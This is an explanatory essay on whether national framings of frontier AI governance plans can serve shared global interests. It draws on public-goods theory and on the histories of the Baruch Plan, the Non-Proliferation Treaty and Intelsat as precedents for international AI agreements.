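# Whether national framings of AI governance plans can serve shared global interests

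## What makes a governance plan national rather than shared

AI governance is the body of rules, agreements and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most plans for governing frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) come from one state or bloc, or from researchers writing with one in mind. On 23 July 2025 the US government published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" and sets out how to win. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and appeals for "global solidarity".

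A governance plan has a national framing if it is presented as a way to protect or advance one state or bloc. It is a shared framework if its rules also bind whoever wrote them and the other parties have a say in its decisions. A plan can be both, because framing is how the plan is described, while its terms determine whether it is shared. For example, a government may defend a treaty at home purely as a gain for its own security and still be bound by it after signing.

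### Justification, control and gains

A plan can be national in its justification (whose interest it cites), its control (who runs the arrangement) or its gains (who benefits). Plans are national in some of these ways but not others more often than their wording suggests. The examples below use an invented state, Arland, and its rival, Borland.

| Justification | Control | Gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
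| National | National | National | Arland bars exports of its best AI models so that its own army and companies have them first. |
| National | National | Shared | To protect its own power grid, Arland pays for a test that exposes sabotage by AI systems, then publishes the test. |
| National | Shared | Shared | Arland and Borland each promise their voters to stop the other. They cap the size of their AI systems and admit inspectors from a joint body in which other states also vote. |
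| Shared | National | Shared | Arland keeps the world's most powerful AI system "for humanity" and gives every country the medicines it helps to design. |
| Shared | National | National | In humanity's name Arland founds a world AI agency, appoints its director and has it license only Arland's companies. |
| Shared | Shared | National | Every member of a world AI fund has a vote, but only Arland's companies can build data centres, so the money ends up there. |

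The published test and the free medicines both reach everyone. Arland can stop the medicines whenever its government changes its mind, but it cannot take back a test that others have copied. Other states are therefore more exposed when they rely on benefits that another government can withdraw.

A plan's stated justification is a poor guide to the rest of it. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu found the same drives for control, legitimacy and influence behind both July 2025 documents. She called the Chinese one "globalist in rhetoric" but designed to legitimise a state-led model abroad. Her article refers to that document by the name of an earlier Chinese initiative, and she infers the motive largely from how China governs AI at home. China's domestic approach is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show who would control the institutions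 China proposes or who would gain from them.

### Interests that states share and interests that divide them

Three dangers threaten every state, whatever its rank, and no government gains from them. The first is loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The second is an attack by a non-state group, such as terrorists who use AI to design a weapon or disable a hospital network. The third is accidental war, which could start if, for example, an AI system misclassified a military exercise as an attack and commanders responded before anyone checked.

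In a joint statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could bring catastrophe for all of humanity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, concludes that no single jurisdiction can contain the harm, and that checking compliance will probably also take international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

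*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a World Internet Conference working group made up mostly of Chinese institutes and companies, reaches much the same view. Its figures support that view less well than its reasoning does. Of the 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, the report counts 322, about 3 per cent, as cross-border attacks on several member states, and the total is not limited to attacks that used AI. The case for a shared interest depends more on the harm a severe failure could cause than on past incidents.

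Even a government that accepts that uncontrolled AI would harm everyone may fear a rival's AI more. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both rivals would be better off if both spent heavily on safety, but each holds back because it suspects the other will put the money into weapons or economic advantage instead.

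That suspicion comes from real conflicts of interest. Only one state can lead, and companies from different countries compete for the same customers. On its *AI Action Plan* website, the US government expects whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. Everyone else would then be following another state's standards. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run effects of AI, described how this conflict can damage the shared interest. If governments expect the first state with superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task) to gain a large strategic advantage, they have a reason to put speed before safety. The shortcuts they take then make loss of control more likely for everyone.

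Strong and weak states also have different interests. Weak states want access to AI without being dominated by whoever supplies it. GIGA Focus (2025), a policy series from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, warns of a hierarchy of "AI-empowered" and "AI-marginalised" countries, as trade barriers leave low-income states dependent on the leaders. Rich allies also worry about dependence. Commenting on the American plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw a tension between calling for dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already feared relying on US cloud providers.

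Access and freedom from domination can conflict, because the quickest way to get advanced AI is often to rent it from a company that a foreign government can order to cut off service. Both can also conflict with safety. Blomquist and colleagues note that poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their development. In the climate talks, the same fear led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but rich ones have more. A state may therefore not support a plan that reduces the danger of losing control of AI if it expects the plan to limit its growth or independence.

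### Global public goods

Economists call a good public when one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A global public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, benefits every country, including those that did not help provide it.

AI itself fits the definition badly, despite its label in the Chinese plan, because companies can refuse to sell a model and governments can block the sale of chips. Safety from runaway AI fits much better, since averting a disaster protects everyone. That also explains why safety is in short supply. A company or state that funds it bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, while others can enjoy the rest without paying.

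How much of the good the world gets depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Let x₁ to xₙ stand for the efforts of n states and X for the amount of the good that all of them receive:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution adds to the total, as with cuts in carbon emissions.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The smallest effort sets the level for all, so one careless party can destroy the good for everyone.
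- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The largest effort sets the level, so one capable party can supply the good for everyone.

If three states make efforts of 9, 6 and 1, the world receives 16 under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

Containing dangerous AI is a weakest-link good, because even if every country but one forbids unsafe training of powerful systems, a laboratory in the remaining country can still endanger them all. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good, because once one team publishes the method, developers anywhere can apply it.

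Hirshleifer found, counterintuitively, that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a member that does too little lowers the result for everyone, including itself, whereas when one success is enough, each member can wait for another to provide it. AI Impacts, using a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett, is more hopeful about best-shot goods such as defence against asteroids, which a single rich country would probably supply because its own survival is worth the expense. The two views are compatible if one state values the good enough to pay for all of it. The weakest-link result offers little reassurance about AI, because it depends on every member wanting the good and being able to afford its share. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that cannot pay inspectors,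 limits the protection everyone else gets.

A national plan can therefore serve shared interests without other states' agreement, since a powerful state that wants safe AI for its own sake may pay for research that helps everyone. Blomquist and colleagues call such a state a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for those with the means and motive to supply a public good whatever others do. They name two obstacles. First, powers that act alone may set off a race that cancels part of the benefit. Second, safety research often improves the systems it studies, which gives governments a motive to keep the results secret. For example, a tool that shows how a model reaches its answers can also help engineers build a stronger one. A best-shot good kept inside a national laboratory protects the rest of the world only from dangers that laboratory would have caused.

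A state acting alone can secure only its own contribution to a weakest-link good. The same is true of what Barrett calls mutual restraint, a good that exists only as long as countries refrain from something. AI Impacts placed one of the largest questions about superintelligence in this category: whether the state that controls it will refrain from keeping the benefits for itself or for its leaders' allies. Technical skill cannot supply that restraint. Barrett's tools for it are treaties, norms and customary law, all of which require other states to take part.

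Governance that starts at the national level can later become international. According to Blomquist and colleagues, nuclear, aviation and food safety all started with local or national rules. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened their standards, and those changes later contributed to international standards. This sequence depends on accidents staying small enough to learn from, and nobody can guarantee that for the most advanced AI.

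### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. A government that securitises AI might use the threat to defend secrecy or emergency powers that its public would otherwise reject.

Securitisation differs from national framing. A minister who promises jobs from AI leadership frames a plan nationally without securitising it, while a scientist who warns of human extinction securitises AI on behalf of everyone. The phrase "national security" often combines the two. Blomquist and colleagues expect a national security framing to bring AI safety more attention and money, but also to narrow the range of risks that officials consider and complicate work with other countries. This is their judgement, which they did not test. Experiments and surveys on the wording of plans provide separate evidence.

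### A test of acceptance and restraint

Two observable facts help show whether a plan served more than one state: whether states that were free to refuse it accepted it, and whether it restrained anyone, including its authors. The plan's wording and its authors' motives cannot show this.

Freedom to refuse matters because a dependent state may sign a plan only because it is dependent. A country is free to refuse if it can turn the plan down without losing something it cannot replace, such as its military protection or its only source of chips. Restraint matters because agreeing to a plan means little if the plan doesn't limit what a country can do. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The refusals show that at least some governments felt free to say no. But the statement,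 as GIGA Focus describes it, affirmed that states should keep sovereign control over their own AI strategies, so the signatories accepted little restraint.

By contrast, export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting out technology abroad, restrict targets that have not agreed to them. They cost companies in the country that imposes them some sales, but they leave that country's government free to build whatever AI it likes.

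The test misses one kind of shared benefit. A state that publishes a safety method needs nobody's acceptance and restrains no one, yet every country may gain. A plan that promises a best-shot good should therefore be judged by whether its author released the result in a form that others could use and keep. This exception does not extend to weakest-link goods or mutual restraint, because a plan that doesn't restrain its own author leaves out one of the parties whose restraint is needed.

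## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States backed both the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which were meant to limit nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work in every country under an international authority, and would have ended with no state owning a bomb. The Soviet Union refused it, even though it treated states equally on paper. The NPT let five states keep their bombs and asked all the others to go without. The Soviet Union helped to write it, and almost every state has since joined despite its open inequality.

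### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government" in the coming talks on atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In response to this national brief, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed international ownership.

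The consultants started with the popular idea that states should outlaw the bomb and admit inspectors, but soon gave it up. A country that produces nuclear fuel for electricity has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so under a simple ban its neighbours would have to trust it not to make one. The consultants concluded that inspection could not solve this problem. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the uranium suitable for weapons, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. Few able scientists would want the job. Without doing research of their own, inspectors would also fall behind, and they could not search for factories that used principles they didn't know about. Each state's suspicion that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

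The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the dangerous plants and do all research on explosives. Governments would keep other research and the safer power reactors, subject to licences, according to the extract in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. This division would make inspection far simpler, because only the Authority could run a diffusion plant and inspectors who found one in national hands would not need to establish its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if a government seized those on its territory, others would see its intentions in time to respond.

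The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that controlling uranium would control the bomb. The consultants conceded that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The plan was also designed to protect American security. One criterion was that a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. The United States could keep making bombs until some stage after the Authority opened. It would release its secrets in steps, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped rival as much as one year out of five. American plants would stay where they were during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". In exchange, the United States would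 give up a monopoly that few people expected to last more than five to twenty years.

The consultants left the order and timing of the steps to negotiators. They thought the plan could work under many schedules, but warned that the choice of schedule might determine whether other states accepted the plan.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates that they represented "the peoples of the world". His plan kept the Authority, added punishments for violators and ruled out any veto on those punishments. Within a week the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), quotes its main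 provision, an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch's speech | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants and materials | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands |
| Inspection | Supports international ownership | Supports international ownership, with guaranteed access | Comes after the ban |
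| Response to violations | Other states act on the warning, alone or together | Agreed penalties that no state can veto | The great powers keep their veto |
| American bombs | Production stops at a stage still to be negotiated | Production stops and the bombs go once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them first |

Baruch defended the veto clause by arguing that a long debate in the Security Council would give a state that had seized one of the Authority's plants the time it needed to build a bomb. This might take twelve months, or less if the state had prepared in secret. The delegates applauded the speech, but many privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

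On paper the clause treated the five permanent members of the Security Council alike, since the United States would lose its veto over punishments too. But in 1946 the United States could expect to win most votes in the Council, where even China's seat belonged to an anti-communist government. By accepting the clause, the Soviet Union would have agreed in advance to let a majority made up largely of countries friendly to the United States punish it.

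The clause also added little protection. Under the consultants' scheme, states that saw a government seize a plant could act without a vote. Punishing a great power would have meant war under either version, and states prepared to fight that war would not have needed a resolution.

The dispute about the order of steps was more fundamental. Each government proposed a sequence in which the other carried the risk if the arrangement collapsed halfway. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and placed its uranium under the Authority while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to fix the stages, but he didn't say who would judge when controls were good enough for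 the United States to give up its weapons.

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin meant little because the plan needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which was the state most likely to build the next bomb and could veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued without result until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

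### Whether other terms could have succeeded

Scholars disagree about how far the Baruch Plan's terms caused its failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which discuss the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, which suggests that the Soviets might have accepted fairer terms. Zaidi and Dafoe list several causes, including early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. If they are right, fairer terms would have removed only some of the obstacles.

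Soviet documents make success look even less likely. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. Both the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch's speech would also have required Stalin to admit foreign inspectors and plant managers to a closed country. The United States gave him little reason for trust, since it kept producing bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Commission was in session.

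Stalin would probably have refused the consultants' version as well, though this is a judgement about his motives, since nobody proposed it to him. Baruch's terms made the refusal easier to defend because other governments shared some of the Soviet doubts about the veto clause. The plan would eventually have restrained the United States more than the NPT does, but only after every other state had accepted controls.

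### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Both superpowers had reason to fear new arsenals, and the Soviet Union most feared a West German bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the number of nuclear states.

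States other than the superpowers also helped shape the treaty. In 1961, Ireland won unanimous support at the UN General Assembly for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. During the negotiations, states without nuclear weapons pressed for an article on disarmament and a stronger one on the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

| Article | What the parties agree to | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
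| I: no transfer | Give nobody nuclear weapons or control over them, and help no state without them to make them | States with weapons |
| II: no acquisition | Neither accept nor build nuclear weapons, and seek no help in making them | States without weapons |
| III: safeguards | Let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | States without weapons |
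| III: exports | Supply nuclear material to states without weapons only under the same checks | All parties |
| IV: peaceful use | Respect each other's right to civilian nuclear energy and share equipment and knowledge | All parties |
| VI: disarmament | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | All parties, above all those with weapons |
| X: withdrawal | Give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests | Any party that wants to leave |

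Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it can join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its nuclear weapons.

The ban on transferring nuclear weapons did restrain the states that drafted it. To reach agreement with the Soviet Union, the United States abandoned plans for a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO allies would have operated together. Article VI, on disarmament, restrains them much less. It sets no deadline or warhead numbers and provides for no inspections, whereas states without nuclear weapons must conclude an inspection agreement by a set deadline and then account for their nuclear material. A nuclear state can therefore postpone disarmament for decades and still claim to be negotiating in good faith.

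The safeguards rely on inspecting plants that remain in national hands, the method that the consultants of 1946 had rejected. It has worked better than they predicted, but not well enough to dismiss their warning. Most states without weapons have kept their promise, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s while the IAEA inspected the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, and since 1997 it has asked states to accept them in a separate protocol.

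### Why states without weapons accepted unequal duties

Regional security gave many governments a reason to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two neighbours that both build bombs each pay for an arsenal and end up in more danger than before. They save money and stay safer by abstaining, provided that each can check on the other, which a treaty with inspectors allows. Latin American governments had reached this conclusion before the superpowers finished drafting the treaty, and in 1967 they agreed in the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

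Despite that logic, some states objected to the unequal terms. Argentina and Brazil called the NPT discriminatory for decades, and joined in 1995 and 1998, after setting up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. India faced China, which the treaty allowed to keep its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan would not give up the option of building them while India kept it. In both cases, forgoing nuclear weapons offered safety only if the neighbour did the same.

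Alliance guarantees mattered most to the states best able to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one, and both were within reach of hostile nuclear powers. They could do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons. The United States also kept nuclear bombs in several allied European countries, and held that this did not violate Article I as long as American forces controlled them. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported that several European governments again had to defend the practice against other parties in 2026.

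States without a nuclear ally received much weaker assurances. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate Security Council action on behalf of any non-nuclear party to the treaty that faced nuclear attack. Each of the three could veto such action, so the promise offered little protection to a state that one of them threatened.

Two other features made the terms easier to accept. Article IV offered help with nuclear energy, which many governments expected to drive economic growth. After objections from Italy and others, the negotiators also limited the treaty's first term to 25 years, with reviews every five years. This let states without nuclear weapons see how the nuclear-armed states behaved before committing permanently.

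Not every state that accepted the treaty did so freely. South Korea began work towards a bomb in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under strong American pressure, while it depended on American troops for its defence. Its ratification is therefore weak evidence that it found the terms fair. Sweden's signature in 1968 is better evidence, because Sweden was neutral and had spent years studying a bomb of its own. India, Pakistan and Israel showed that states could refuse to join, although each later went without the full civilian nuclear trade that members enjoy.

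### Membership and the 1995 extension

The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). France and China stayed out until 1992. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined soon afterwards. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

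North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, is the only party that has announced its withdrawal. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration, it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. The UN still includes North Korea in its total of parties because the other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. The case exposed a gap between Articles IV and X, since a state can build up nuclear skills and materials as a member and then leave with them.

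When the first 25 years ran out in 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They gave up the power to let the treaty lapse, which had been their best leverage over the nuclear states. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

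Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances, cost and technical difficulty also held states back. Its effect on existing arsenals is harder to see. The nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Swedish figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The world total was close to 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and separate deals between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

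### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties met in New York for four weeks, but the meeting ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. It was the first time they had failed three times in a row (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). They had last agreed on one in 2010.

A sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" caused the final breakdown. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on better reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament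 looks even further away* (2026).

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, pointed out that a single regional issue had also caused deadlock in 2015 and in 2022, and argued that the conferences should not focus on such issues. That would help them to agree on a text, but the text might contain little. Long before the dispute over Iran reached its peak, the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else in 2026, had worked together to limit their own obligations by removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft, as Flatoff and Kimball describe. According to the United Nations, the deleted passages included those on no first use, on a successor to New START and on the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The draft also lost a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

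The failure did not change any legal duties, and the treaty remains in force. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the divisions in all three areas of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. The next review conference will take place in 2031.

### How far the nuclear analogy extends to AI

Proposals for an "NPT for AI" are modeled on the treaty's exchange of restraint for benefits. Hatz found that writers who draw on nuclear history also stress how much AI differs, and several of these differences affect particular parts of that exchange.

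In the 1968 treaty, governments made promises about weapons they already owned. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that promised not to transfer it would first need laws to control what those companies sell, publish and store abroad. This difficulty has a precedent, since Article III of the treaty already obliges governments to control nuclear exports by private firms.

Copying is a more serious problem. A state that gives away a bomb no longer has it, but a company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, still has them, and every recipient can make more copies. One breach of a no-transfer rule could therefore spread a system everywhere, irreversibly. Copying also makes disarmament harder to prove. South Africa could show inspectors its records and its uranium, but a state that claims to have deleted a model cannot show that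 no copy survives.

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, and a country can run power stations and hospitals without them. But an AI model that helps an attacker find flaws in software may also help a company repair them. A duty not to acquire the most capable systems would therefore require a state to give up far more than Article II does, unless the parties could separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Hickey, one of the researchers in the review, argues that verification will depend on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart.

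Judged by the consultants' remark about clay and iron, AI resembles uranium in one respect, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. Baker, who studied how states have verified nuclear agreements, concludes that checks on AI could become manageable if they concentrate on such hardware and if work on the methods starts early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but see limits to the comparison, since chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. Once a model's weights have leaked, a copy can also run without the hardware that trained it, so controlling chips could at best slow the making of new models and could not recover leaked ones.

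AI also lacks a fixed line for dividing states, whereas the negotiators of 1968 could sort them by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before a certain date. AI capabilities improve by degrees, and systems that only a few laboratories can build in one year may be widely available a few years later. A treaty that named today's leaders and today's dangerous models would soon need revision, but the NPT is very hard to amend because Article VIII requires the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

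The political conditions also differ. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the bomb could do, but states still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the leading powers will accept a multilateral agreement until they agree on what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. In her view, a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI still offers a lesson, and bold plans such as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. Her sample favours that conclusion because she included only works that use nuclear cases to draw lessons for AI and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a case in depth. The conclusion is still sound for problems that do not depend on the technology. For example, if the country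 that leads in AI offered to stop once inspections worked, its rivals would have to open their data centres while it remained ahead. They would face the same risk that the Soviet Union faced in 1946, that the plan would collapse halfway.

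## Intelsat: an American-led satellite venture that became shared

In 1964, America's allies accepted a large American lead in satellite communications, where far less was at stake than in nuclear weapons. They joined Intelsat, a venture that built the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. An American company held 61 per cent of the votes, but the founding agreement set a date for renegotiation. The treaty that followed took effect in 1973. It gave every member state a vote in an assembly and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board.

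### American motives

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount the venture's origins in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country trailed the Soviet Union in crewed flight but led in communications satellites. In May, Kennedy promised Congress a global satellite system as well as a Moon landing. His government hoped that satellites would spread American culture in developing countries and help keep them from aligning with the Soviet Union. It also wanted to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, whose planned network would mainly have served rich countries.

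In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, and told it to build a satellite communications system with other countries. No foreign government had pressed for this. The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but a network imposed on others would have made poor propaganda, and a satellite link to another country also needs a ground station there.

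American officials chose their negotiating partners carefully. They avoided the United Nations because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state and the Soviet Union to stall. When the Europeans formed a bloc, the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that the American side had even told Soviet officials, its rivals, why the United States should have the "main influence over early years".

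### The interim agreements of 1964

Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 signatories on the first day, 20 August 1964. An annex to the agreements, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 expected members and gives each a quota. The quota set a member's votes and its share of both ownership and the estimated $200 million cost. Comsat, which signed for the United States, had 61.0 per cent. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. The European members together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them.

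The negotiators based these quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American figure. Later members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83), which guaranteed it a majority for as long as the interim agreements lasted.

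The governing committee tried to act unanimously. When it could not, ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so Comsat could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed Comsat's votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together held fewer than that, so Comsat needed some European support. But if the committee had not settled certain questions about the first satellites within 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries held at the start. The Europeans could therefore delay the system but not stop it. As manager, Comsat was also responsible for designing, buying and operating the satellites.

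### Why the partners accepted

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they had neither the satellites nor the rockets. Their first launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979. They could have kept using undersea cables, but if they wanted satellites soon, they had to deal with the United States. Their acceptance of the terms in 1964 is therefore weak evidence that they found them fair.

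The terms gave members more than a service to rent. Members owned their ground stations, earned a return on their investment and could use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties. When bids were comparable, Comsat had to try to distribute contracts among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting with the Europeans in Rome, had listed giving foreign companies a chance to compete for such work as one of the American objectives.

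The partners also obtained a promise to renegotiate the terms. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. Any new arrangement had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

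This suited both sides. According to Forethought, everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans would bargain from a stronger position later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, because they suited both developing countries and the American military.

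The deadline was weak because Article XV kept the interim agreement in force until another replaced it. The United States had to hold talks on time, but if the talks had failed, Comsat would have kept its majority. The partners' main protection was their right to leave on three months' notice.

### The definitive agreements of 1973

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". The central question was how far to internationalise it. Japan and Australia, which the United States had brought into the first talks to balance the Europeans, proposed the compromise that became the basis of the new treaty. Negotiators finished in May 1971, and the treaty entered into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date.

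The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) changed both the votes and the management:

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Body in which all states sit | None | Assembly of Parties, with one vote per state |
| Governing board | Committee with votes by quota | Board of Governors with votes by use |
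| Largest member's vote | 61.0 per cent at the start, never below about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Major decisions | The largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then a director general who answers to the board |
| Separate satellite systems | Members commit to a single global system | Members may build them after consultation |

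The 40 per cent cap would not have ended the American veto by itself. If the United States held 40 per cent of the votes, the other governors held only 60 per cent, less than the two-thirds needed to pass a proposal. But under the alternative rule, a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies on the board to block a proposal, whereas under the interim agreements it had needed none.

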